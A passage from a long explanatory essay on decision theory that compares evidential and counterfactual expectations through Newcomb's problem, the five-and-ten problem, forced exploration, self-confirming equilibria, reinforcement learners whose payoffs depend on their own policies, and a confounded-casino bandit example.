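Demski's negative claim, that the physical hypothesis can remain dominant forever with open contracts, also needs a proof. The calculation with equal stakes covers only one betting strategy. A full proof would have to show that no efficiently computable strategy lets traders who back the logical hypothesis profit without limit. It should also establish whether the probability the market assigns to the physical hypothesis rises or stays where it started. Demski raised both questions in 2021 but did not answer them.

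In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proved that a certain kind of learner ends up taking one box. In their theory, a hypothesis gives a recommended action and a predicted reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, and may dismiss it only if the tests show that the actual reward falls short of the prediction. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed its average reward in the long run.

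They build such an agent with an auction. In each round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A small regular allowance lets hypotheses that have lost everything bid again, so the agent never completely stops testing them.

In the repeated $1 and $10 game, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $10 breaks even every time it wins. If a hypothesis recommends both boxes and promises $11, it pays $11 and receives $1 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an easily identified option pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. Here the amount is $10, so the agent takes one box in all but a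 vanishing fraction of rounds.

The auction scores a hypothesis only in rounds where the agent follows its recommendation, much as a conditional bet counts only when its condition is true. The theory leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined, so the claim that two-boxing would have paid $11 cannot be stated in it. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can learn to take one box without determining what taking both would have paid. It does not show that a counterfactual expectation converges to the evidential one, because these agents have no separate counterfactual expectation.

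Theories of learning from repeated choices more often aim for low regret, which is the difference between what the best option would have paid and what the agent received. If the boxes' contents are fixed, an agent that always takes one box in the small game earns $10 a round with a regret of $1, because taking both would have paid $11, whereas an agent that always takes both earns $1 with no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example with an agent that can randomise. As its probability of one-boxing rises from 0 to 1, its expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and its regret rises from 0 to 0.25. They conclude that low regret is a poor requirement for rationality, because an agent that meets it can receive less. Two-boxers can reply, as they usually do, that the richer agents' boxes already had more money in them.

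Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, ran a simulated agent on the same $1 and $10 payoffs. The agent compared policies, each a fixed probability of taking one box, and picked the one with the best guaranteed average reward. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy in reading its policy was above 55%. But the programmers had given the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that it had nothing to learn. The 1,000 simulated rounds therefore tested a policy that the agent could have computed before the first round.

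## What about actions that are never taken?

Refunded bets correct the price of an action only if the agent sometimes takes it. The other arguments for agreement have the same limit, which begins to matter well before an action's probability reaches zero. The table shows what happens to one-boxing in the $1 and $10 game against a perfect predictor as the agent grows more confident that it will take both boxes.

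| Probability of one-boxing | Gap for one-boxing | Most the agent would pay for the sure-loss bet | Expected one-boxing results in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | $2.50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | −9 | $0.90 | 100 |
| 0.001 | −9.99 | $0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | undefined | $0 | 0 |

As the probability of one-boxing falls, the gap between the two expectations grows, while the bookmaker's profit and the agent's evidence shrink. When that probability is zero, the ratio formula divides zero by zero, every bet conditional on one-boxing is void, and the agent has no results to learn from. Demski calls this the major caveat to his case. Even if the two expectations must agree for every action an agent keeps taking, a causal agent and an evidential agent could still settle permanently on different actions.

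An agent that has to estimate its probabilities runs into trouble even before an action's probability reaches zero. Conditional estimates become less accurate as the condition becomes less likely, and *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds that they may be nonsense for an action the agent almost certainly won't take. If an agent's probabilities are reliable only to within 0.001, its evidential expectation of an action with a probability of 0.0005 could be almost anything.

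Demski has a weaker betting argument for actions with zero probability. Suppose the agent is certain to take both boxes, so cdt(one-box) is 0, and some method assigns 10 to edt(one-box). The bookmaker can't sell this agent a bet on one-boxing, so he pays it $1 to accept one. If the agent takes one box, it will receive the box's contents minus $5, which means it will owe $5 if the box is empty. The agent accepts because it is sure the bet will never apply.

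During the choice, the bookmaker offers to cancel the contract for $2. The agent counterfactually expects that taking one box would bring it nothing and leave it owing $5, so it ranks "take one box and cancel" above "take one box", although cancelling would lose it $1 overall on the two deals whatever the box held. But the agent takes both boxes, never cancels, and keeps the bookmaker's dollar. Demski objects only that causal decision theory ranks an action with a certain loss above the same action without the loss.

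Even this complaint doesn't show that the gap is at fault. Suppose the contract required the agent to pay $5 if it took one box. An agent certain to take both boxes would sign that for $1 as well, and would rank one-boxing with a $2 cancellation above one-boxing with a $5 debt. It would do so even if its two expectations of one-boxing were equal. The ranking arises because the agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which makes it willing to sign anything that depends on one-boxing.

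### The five-and-ten problem

An action with a probability of zero can cause trouble even without a predictor or hidden cause. Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the standard example. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It lives in a deterministic world, knows its own source code, and has concluded that it will certainly take the $5.

Under the evidential rule, the agent needs to know its expected payoff given that it takes the $10. If the probability of taking the $10 were some positive number ε, the answer would be 10ε/ε = 10, however small ε was. If the probability is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the agent may fill in any number. If it fills in 0, it takes the $5. Its belief that it would not take the $10 is then correct, and it never sees anything that contradicts its belief about what the $10 would have paid.

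An agent certain that it will take the $10 may likewise believe anything about taking the $5. That belief could be just as false, but the agent still gets the larger amount.

An agent using physical causal decision theory avoids the bad result. It sets the action directly, finds that taking the $10 would bring $10, and takes it. Taylor notices an oddity here too, which is that in a deterministic world, an agent that was always going to take the $10 can take the $5 only if a physical law fails, and such a failure might have other consequences.

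The broader sense of "counterfactual expectation" does less to rule out false beliefs about actions that are never taken. An agent with unrestricted counterfactual beliefs could be sure that it would get nothing by taking the $10. Under the consistency condition, taking the $10 would refute this belief, but the agent never takes it. If the agent also sets its evidential expectation for taking the $10 to 0, the two expectations agree, but both are wrong.

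### Keeping every action possible

Forced exploration solves the five-and-ten problem. If the agent takes each bill at least 1% of the time, both conditional expectations exist and are correct. The agent then takes the $10 in the other rounds, and exploring costs it an average of five cents a round (1% of $5).

The agent can reduce this loss by exploring less over time. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, it expects to explore only about 14 times in the first million rounds, but the expected total grows without limit. Demski suspects that the two expectations would still converge if exploration faded this way, though he has not proved it.

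However, an agent whose exploration fades at this rate may never learn about features of its environment that appear only at increasingly long intervals, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an action has an unusual effect only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. On average, the agent explores in just one of those rounds over its whole life, and there is about a 29% chance that it explores in none.

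Exploration also means that the records show what happens when something forces the agent to take an action, which may differ from what would happen if the agent chose that action for a reason. In a problem by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that nearly always takes $1 rather than $100 takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disturbed its decision, and then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. The evidential expectation of taking the $100 is therefore −$900. This figure is accurate, and it leads the agent to keep taking the $1.

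A second repair keeps the agent from becoming certain that it won't take an action, without changing what it does. The agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If its proof system proves only true statements, the system can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would find the proof and take the $10. Demski, who calls this the chicken rule, adds the principle that an agent should give zero probability only to what it has disproved. The $10 then keeps a positive probability, and the rule never forces the agent to take it.

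But a positive probability doesn't ensure a sensible conditional expectation. The discussion of Taylor's post raises the possibility that such an agent takes a certain action only in worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent, and almost anything might follow from taking it there. The rule also fails for an agent that consults an accurate model of its own probabilities instead of a proof system. If the agent takes an action exactly when the model gives it a probability of zero, no probability the model gives can be right, as in the liar paradox. In a version Demski mentions, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small threshold. This doesn't require exact certainty, but it amounts to forced exploration again.

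### Limits of agents that explore less and less

Karl Popper's axioms for probability treat conditional probabilities as basic, so P(B | A) can have a value even when P(A) is zero. Demski explains that this is roughly equivalent to allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If taking the $10 has an infinitesimal probability i, its evidential expectation is 10i/i = 10. Infinitesimal probabilities also remove the need for the exploration assumption in his theorem about agents that know their own mixed strategy, because the action's probability still cancels in the proof when it is infinitesimal.

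Popper's axioms require an agent's conditional probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine what the agent should expect from the $10. The agent could give nearly all of the infinitesimal probability to worlds in which the bill is a forgery, which would make its evidential expectation close to 0. Demski accepts that the hard part is deciding how to assign these probabilities, especially when the agent is uncertain about logic or about its own code.

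Taylor's Conditional Oracle EDT (COEDT) assigns expectations to actions that are never taken. She starts from the observation that the bad belief in the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimate becomes perfect as soon as it gives taking the $10 any probability. In COEDT, the agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that reports which of two conditional probabilities is greater. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given one action or the other, and takes the better one. Taylor counts the $10 as a win and the $5 as a loss. The oracle answers questions about an agent that consults it, so its answers must be consistent with the behaviour they produce.

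1. Choose the oracle at random, giving every possible set of answers some probability. Some oracles would send the agent to the $10 and some to the $5, so both actions have positive probability and both conditionals exist.
2. Work out the correct answers for this random choice. The agent wins with probability 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, however rarely it takes the $10.
3. Repeat this with random choices that come closer and closer to the oracle the agent will really use. Keep only the answers that are limits of correct answers, or mixtures of such limits.
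4. Require these answers to match the oracle that the random choices were approaching.

Taylor proves that an oracle meeting the last condition always exists, at least when the agent can ask only finitely many questions. She also proves that in the five-and-ten problem, such an oracle always leads the agent to take the $10. Taking the $5 with certainty fails the condition because, under every nearby random choice, the answer is that the $10 is better. She compares this with trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, in which each player's strategy must still make sense if the players occasionally make mistakes.

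The agent in the limit never has to explore, but it relies on imaginary agents that do. Taylor found a problem with this after publishing. Suppose a first agent can stop the game, for a payoff of 0, or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. Suppose also that in the approximating cases the second agent chooses 1 only once in a thousand times, and that the first agent has stopped the game on 60% of those occasions. Choosing 1 is then worth 0.4 on average, and choosing 1/2 is worth about 0.5. These values stay the same even if the frequency of choosing 1 shrinks to zero, so in the limit the second agent always chooses 1/2. It gives in to a threat that the first agent has zero probability of carrying out. Taylor calls this a serious problem for sequential decisions, although she thinks a different construction could fix it.

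COEDT doesn't help in the cosmic-ray problem either. Because of the ray, the agent has a small but fixed probability of taking the $100. The expectation conditional on taking it is therefore already well defined, at −$900, and taking limits doesn't change it.

More generally, Demski asks why a causal agent's counterfactual beliefs about actions it never takes should match the conditional beliefs that COEDT gives an evidential agent. One could require causal agents to be limits of exploring agents too, and then apply the arguments for agreement to the exploring agents, but he admits that he has no independent reason for that requirement.

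### The scary door

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can work out the right answer without taking the $10. Demski contrasts this with the scary door problem, in which an agent believes that doors of a certain shade of red may hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. The agent can't learn much about whether the monsters exist without opening such a door. If there are no monsters, it would sometimes have good reasons to open one.

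An agent forced to explore will eventually open a door. If it opens each door with 1% probability, it has a 99.3% chance of opening at least one of the first 500 it meets. An agent that always refuses is safe from monsters, but it may be missing something valuable and will never find out. COEDT doesn't remove this conflict between safety and learning, because the agent is uncertain about the world, not about its own choice.

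Cohen and colleagues proved that the conflict is very general. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. If no course of action in the real environment brings close to the maximum reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything it keeps getting the chance to try. If it never tried something, or eventually stopped trying it, it would do badly in an environment that matches the real one so far but would give maximum reward forever after one more try.

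Suppose an agent keeps trying an action that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer do anything dangerous to itself has lost most of its abilities.

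The guarantee requires only that the agent do as well as it can from its current situation. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent caught in a trap meets this standard, because every action is then equally bad and none is better than the one it takes.

Agents that weigh the risks by their own beliefs don't have this guarantee. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports a proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is sure to learn optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent may stop experimenting even when experimenting is safe, like Rothschild's seller who settles on an inferior price.

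Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring. Their agent hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, and it needs the mentor less and less. But it has no guarantee about actions the mentor never takes.

The two expectations can also stay different in the scary door example. Suppose opening a safe door is worth 10, releasing a monster is worth −10,000, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of a monster. Its counterfactual expectation of opening the door is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1. Suppose it also suspects that its makers gave it an instinct to open red doors almost only when they are safe, so that the chance of a monster given that it opens one is 0.01%. Its evidential expectation is then about 9. The agent can test this only by opening a door, which it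 won't do if it acts on its counterfactual expectation. Being more patient doesn't help because a patient agent gives more weight to a permanent loss, as in the earlier discounting example.

Demski accepts that such an agent may believe forever that the two expectations differ, but he still distrusts this belief, calling it "potentially rational but never defensible". He thinks agents with plenty of information never end up with it. He is therefore tempted to require the two expectations to agree from the start, on the principle that a prior shouldn't include possibilities that we know enough evidence would eliminate.

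A causalist won't accept that description of well-informed agents. In repeated play of Newcomb's problem, no evidence eliminates the belief that two-boxing would have paid $11, so Demski's principle doesn't rule it out. The principle applies better to the door example, since opening enough doors would show whether the instinct could be trusted. But the agent is right not to collect that evidence, so it is odd to call the agent's belief indefensible because of it.

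### Two accurate forecasts, two different choices

The two rules give different results in XOR blackmail even when each agent knows exactly what will happen to it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, termites would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000. As before, an agent that will pay gets the letter only if there are no termites, and an agent that will refuse gets it only if there are termites.

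Once the letter has arrived, the evidential expectations are −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so an evidential agent pays. The physical counterfactual expectations depend on what the agent expects to do, because the agent infers from this whether it has termites.

| | Agent certain that it will pay | Agent certain that it will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites? | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual expectation of paying | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
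| Counterfactual expectation of refusing | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Refusing is better by $1,000 in both columns, so a causal agent refuses. It correctly expects to lose $1,000,000, while the evidential agent pays and correctly expects to lose $1,000. (Demski writes that both agents expect to escape the disaster, but under the terms of the letter a refuser who receives it has termites.) Each agent's two expectations are equal and correct for the action it takes. The agents disagree only about the action they don't take, so neither will see a result that shows it to be wrong.

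People who would refuse to pay lose less on average than people who would pay, even though payers do far better among those who receive the letter. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay receive the letter in the other 99% of cases, and lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Refusing saves $990 on average and never causes an infestation.

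Self-knowledge doesn't change the evidential agent's choice, because paying is evidence of a sound house even if the agent understands its own reasons perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the agent will refuse only if it assigns zero probability to paying, so that it can't condition on paying. This is the five-and-ten problem again, except that here the agent benefits from being certain that it won't pay. Taylor's construction would define the missing conditional expectation, and the agent would then pay.

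Demski's intuition is that the case shouldn't count against him, because he expects causal and evidential agents to choose alike only in a class of problems that excludes it. That restriction may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from his arguments from learning and betting.

### False beliefs that nobody tests

Economists have studied a similar problem in games. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do, and the players know what would happen if one of them alone did something different. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens the second condition. Each player still responds as well as possible to their own beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about the moves that players actually make. The players may repeat such a game forever without seeing anything that contradicts their false beliefs about other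 moves.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), by the same two economists, gives an example with three players who move in turn. Each can pass or drop. Dropping ends the game, with a payoff of 1 for the player who drops and nothing for the others. If all three pass, each gets 2. Suppose player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would drop. Player 2 would therefore drop, and player 1, who knows this, drops first. Player 2 never gets to move and so never discovers the mistake, and all three players earn less than if they had all passed.

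Impatient players can keep many false beliefs of this kind. Fudenberg and Levine ask which false beliefs survive when players are patient and therefore experiment. Their example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi that required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he drowned, the accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This law deters false accusations only if people believe that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

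If the law had claimed that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people would have committed a few crimes, noticed that lightning was no more likely to strike them, and stopped believing the claim. The belief about the river is harder to test, because someone can make a false accusation only after a crime, and crimes are rare if the law works. Suppose an accuser has a discount factor of 0.99 per period but can accuse someone only once in a hundred periods. A payoff at the next opportunity then counts only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much as one now, so even a patient accuser may decide that the experiment isn't worth the risk. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs are more durable if testing them takes two departures from normal play instead of one.

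False beliefs about untried actions can also affect policy. The economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships observed under one government policy may not hold under another. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) attribute this problem to such beliefs.

Reasoning can remove some of the errors that experience leaves in place. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict moves they have never seen. In the three-player game, player 2 could work out that player 3 would pass, because player 3 prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. The agent in the five-and-ten problem can correct its belief about the $10 by similar reasoning.

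Player 2 mistakenly expects player 3 to drop, which would make passing worth nothing to player 2. Player 2's counterfactual and evidential expectations of passing are therefore both 0, with no gap between them, but the true value of passing is 2. Passing once would correct both expectations.

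## What do learning algorithms do when payoffs depend on their own choices?

Player 2's mistake survives only because player 2 never passes, so a learner that keeps trying every option would not make it. But such a learner has another problem when people respond to its habits. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful driving probably does better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But if all such cars then drive carefully and people know it, other drivers may start cutting in front of them, making journeys much longer and removing some of the safety benefit. The experiment removed hidden causes, as a medical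 trial does, but it measured what careful driving achieves when nobody expects it.

### Learners that rate single actions

Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners, which are programs that improve by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their learners estimate the reward that follows each action, update that estimate after every trial, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. A learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes its actions, like the mixed strategies in earlier sections. The reward may depend on the policy as well as the action.

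In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability of one-boxing, p, and fills the large box with probability p. The small box holds $1 and the large box, when filled, holds $10, so one-boxing pays 10p dollars on average and two-boxing pays 1 + 10p. For a given policy, the action gives no further information about whether the large box is full, so the counterfactual and evidential expectations of each action are equal.

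Bell and colleagues study learners that, in the long run, take only the actions they rate highest, and whose estimates become accurate for a policy if they settle on it. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where no other action would earn more than the ones it takes, as long as the policy stays the same. If another action did earn more, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns $1 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing, which earns $1 a round.

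The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, action 1 always pays 1 more than action 2, but both payoffs fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The best policy takes action 1 in 50.5% of rounds and averages a payoff of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy takes action 1 every time and averages −24. The two expectations of each action are equal throughout this example, so a learner can do very badly even when they agree.

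The theorem restricts where a learner can settle, but some learners never settle. Suppose a learner rates each action by its average payoff so far, and explores less and less often but never stops. If it starts by taking one box, one-boxing averages about $10. When it occasionally tries both boxes, it gets about $11, because the predictor still expects one-boxing. Once the average for two-boxing rises above $10, the learner switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, which now pays only $1. One payoff of $1 offsets nine of $11, so the learner soon returns to one box. It keeps switching briefly to two-boxing, but less often as exploration fades, and the share of rounds in which it takes one box approaches 100%.

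A learner that starts by taking both boxes keeps doing so, because it earns almost nothing when it experiments with taking one. The same program can therefore end up earning about $10 or about $1 a round, depending on how it starts. Bell and colleagues' theorems about long-run frequencies allow both outcomes. Bell and colleagues also show that a learner that stops exploring may settle on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

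### Learners that cannot settle

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the learner's policy and chooses his city with the same probabilities as the learner. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of staying and fleeing. A learner that always takes its best-rated action, apart from a small amount of exploration, never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. It goes to one city until its record there is bad enough, then switches to the other. With 1% exploration, it survives only about 2% of rounds, whereas a learner that mixed evenly would survive half of them.

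Another kind of learner, softmax, gives every action some probability but favours the better-rated ones. The programmer gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which makes the learner favour them more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability a, the average reward is 10a in Damascus and 5a + 10(1 − a) in Aleppo. These are equal when a is 2/3, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling rates, and the learner reliably found this mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

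Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture, but a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They proved that, with probability 1, a softmax learner never settles on a policy on this problem if it keeps exploring and adjusts its estimates at the same rate for all actions.

They suspect that the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss costs 10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. In their simulations, a learner with 1% exploration kept switching between the three moves and stayed with each one for longer and longer. They have not proved that this continues forever. If it does, the average payoff of a move may never settle either, in which case the two expectations have no fixed value to converge to.

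### Learners that rate whole policies

A learner facing the predictor that knows p could compare policies instead of actions. A policy of one-boxing with probability p earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (1 + 10p) = 1 + 9p

This rises from $1 to $10 as p rises from 0 to 1, so the learner should always take one box. The payoffs are the same as before, but the answer is different because the learner now evaluates a policy by how well it does when the predictor knows about it. Previously, it evaluated an action by how well it does when the predictor expects something else.

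Oesterheld's 2018 claim that repeating what has worked well leads to evidential choice therefore depends on what the learner keeps records of. Bell and colleagues explain that in earlier work of this kind, including Oesterheld's, the learner usually rated whatever it chose, often a whole policy. Their own learners choose policies but rate actions.

The distinction disappears if the predictor foresees each act, because the recorded payoffs are then $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early experiment that ran unmodified reinforcement learning on Newcomb's problem. The algorithm reached the solution that maximises expected utility, which is how people traditionally describe the argument for one-boxing.

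The source of the reward also matters. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer. If the overseer scores actions by their expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's. For example, suppose the overseer thinks the large box is equally likely to be full or empty, and scores each act by its physical counterfactual expectation. One-boxing then scores 5 and two-boxing scores 6, so a learner that repeats whatever has scored well will take both boxes.

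Aryal and colleagues report that their 2026 agent, which also compares policies, finds the best policy in the variant of Death in Damascus that pays 5 for dying in Aleppo. But the programmers supplied the rules of the problem, as they did in the Newcomb test.

Another of their experiments had no predictor but gave the agent something to learn. One of two levers paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and in "risky" worlds the better-paying lever occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. Their agent guarded against the worst case, while an ordinary Bayesian learner started with a fixed estimate of how common risky worlds were. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian learner's estimate was 1%, its median total regret was about 610, against about 10 for the cautious agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian learner's estimate was correct, its median regret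 was about 0.4, against 40 for the cautious agent. Guarding against traps adds little regret where traps are common, but where they are rare it keeps the agent from learning to use the better lever.

### Predictions that a learner can check

Repeating what has worked well can also fail because of when the learner tries each option. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learner that picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number, while a rival picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2.

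Suppose half the lists contain 0.2 and 0.4, and the other half contain 0.6 and 0.9. If the learner tries the first policy only on the low lists and the rival only on the high ones, it records an average of 0.4 for the first policy and 0.6 for the rival. But over all the lists, the first policy would average 0.65 and the rival 0.5. The learner's records are misleading in the same way as the hospital's, where the patients who got the drug were sicker. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that any fixed testing schedule will be biased in some environment. Choosing tests at random would solve the problem, but they don't want their theory to require a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

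They solve this by having each hypothesis predict its reward in advance, as in the auction that led an agent to take one box in the repeated game. The policy of picking the largest number predicts a reward of 0.4 on a low list and 0.9 on a high one and is right every time, so a biased schedule can't discredit it.

As in the repeated game, the agent must not keep overestimating its reward, and it needs good reason to reject a hypothesis. It rejects a hypothesis when it expects less reward than the hypothesis predicts. It may do this in infinitely many rounds only if the total shortfall between the predicted rewards and the rewards it receives when testing the hypothesis grows without limit.

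Oesterheld and colleagues apply these requirements to a choice between a sure 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 in this problem and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent could know everything and always choose the best option here. If it knew it would take the sure 1/2, the gamble would be worth 1, so it would take the gamble. If it knew it would take the gamble, the gamble would be worth 0, so it would take the sure 1/2.

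Their learner avoids this contradiction as follows.

1. One hypothesis recommends the sure 1/2 and predicts a reward of 1/2. It is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.
2. From some point on, the agent's own estimate is therefore at least 1/2.
3. The agent can't keep overestimating, so its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the long run.
4. The gamble pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent must therefore take the sure 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

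The agent still tests the gamble occasionally. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends the gamble and predicts 1 has to outbid the hypothesis that predicts 1/2, so it loses at least 1/2 each time it wins. Under one allowance scheme in the paper, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/n in round n, or about 14 in total over the first million rounds. If the hypothesis that recommends the gamble is first, it can therefore win only about 30 times in those rounds.

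Whenever the agent takes the sure 1/2, a physical causalist will say that the gamble would have paid 1, but the theory leaves that payoff undefined. An agent that can't randomise unpredictably can't achieve low regret here, because its other option always looks better afterwards. Judged by the rewards it receives, though, the agent does as well as it can.

The result for Newcomb's problem requires that taking one box always pays $10, so the predictor must foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. In Bell and colleagues' theorem, the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's choices. A learner that usually takes both boxes will therefore get nothing from most of its tests of taking one box, and the guarantee of $10 does not apply.

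Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two of their learners playing a game against each other. Each must eventually average at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. They prove that the pair can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners can come to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. But the theorem doesn't show that the learners will cooperate, and it also allows patterns that are worse for both than cooperation.

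### The casino that reads its customers

A learner whose final choice no one foresees can sometimes do better than either expectation suggests by taking into account what it was about to do. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with a casino that has two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Drunkenness and blinking together determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play, although the gambler doesn't know this, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly.

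| Situation | Machine the gambler prefers | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time, an average of 15%. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, which inspectors check by sending gamblers to machines at random. Machine 1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

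Both machines have an evidential expectation of 0.15 and a counterfactual expectation of 0.30, so they look equally good on either measure. But a gambler who always plays the machine they were not inclined to play wins 45% of the time on average (50%, 50%, 40% and 40% in the four cases), which is as often as someone who could see every hidden fact could win.

The randomised trial can't reveal this strategy, because it mixes people who wanted machine 1 with people who wanted machine 2. The gap formula recovers the missing number from the two sets of records. Half the gamblers prefer machine 1, so

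0.30 − 0.15 = 0.5 × (x − 0.15)

where x is how often machine 1 would pay the people who prefer machine 2. Solving for x gives 0.45. Here E(C | not a), the term that records of chosen actions never show, is exactly what the gambler needs to know. The inspectors' trial makes it measurable because the casino can't foresee or respond to the random assignment.

Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated learners in this casino. A standard learner that ignored its inclination accumulated an average regret of about 150 over 1,000 plays, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. A learner that recorded its inclination before choosing had a regret of about 11. A version that also started with the records of habitual play and explored more efficiently reduced this to about 1.

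The next example has the same inclinations but different payout rates. The evidential and counterfactual rules give different results, and neither leads to the best strategy.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers who choose it by habit | 40% | 15% |
| Gamblers whom a coin sends there | 35% | 37.5% |
| Gamblers who were inclined to play the other machine | 30% | 60% |

Machine 1 has the higher win rate in the habitual records, but machine 2 has the higher win rate in the randomised trial. A gambler who relied on the habitual records and always played machine 1 would win only 35% of the time, because the 40% win rate in those records comes from people who were already inclined to play it. Always playing machine 2 wins 37.5% of the time. Gamblers who go against their inclination win 45% of the time on average, with half of them winning 30% of the time and the other half 60%.

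The inclination plays the same role as Eells's metatickle. In the first casino, a gambler who notices a preference for machine 1 should expect to win 15% of the time on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2. If nothing else links the final choice to the payout, these are both the evidential and the counterfactual expectations. Conditioning on the hidden influence makes the two expectations equal, and it can change both of them.

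This strategy works only if the machines respond to drunkenness and blinking, and not to the final choice. A perfect Newcomb predictor would foresee that someone would act against their inclination, and would fill or empty the large box accordingly. The gambler must also be able to tell which machine they first felt like playing, and this may become hard after a few weeks of reversing every choice.

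### Trusting a choice one has not made yet

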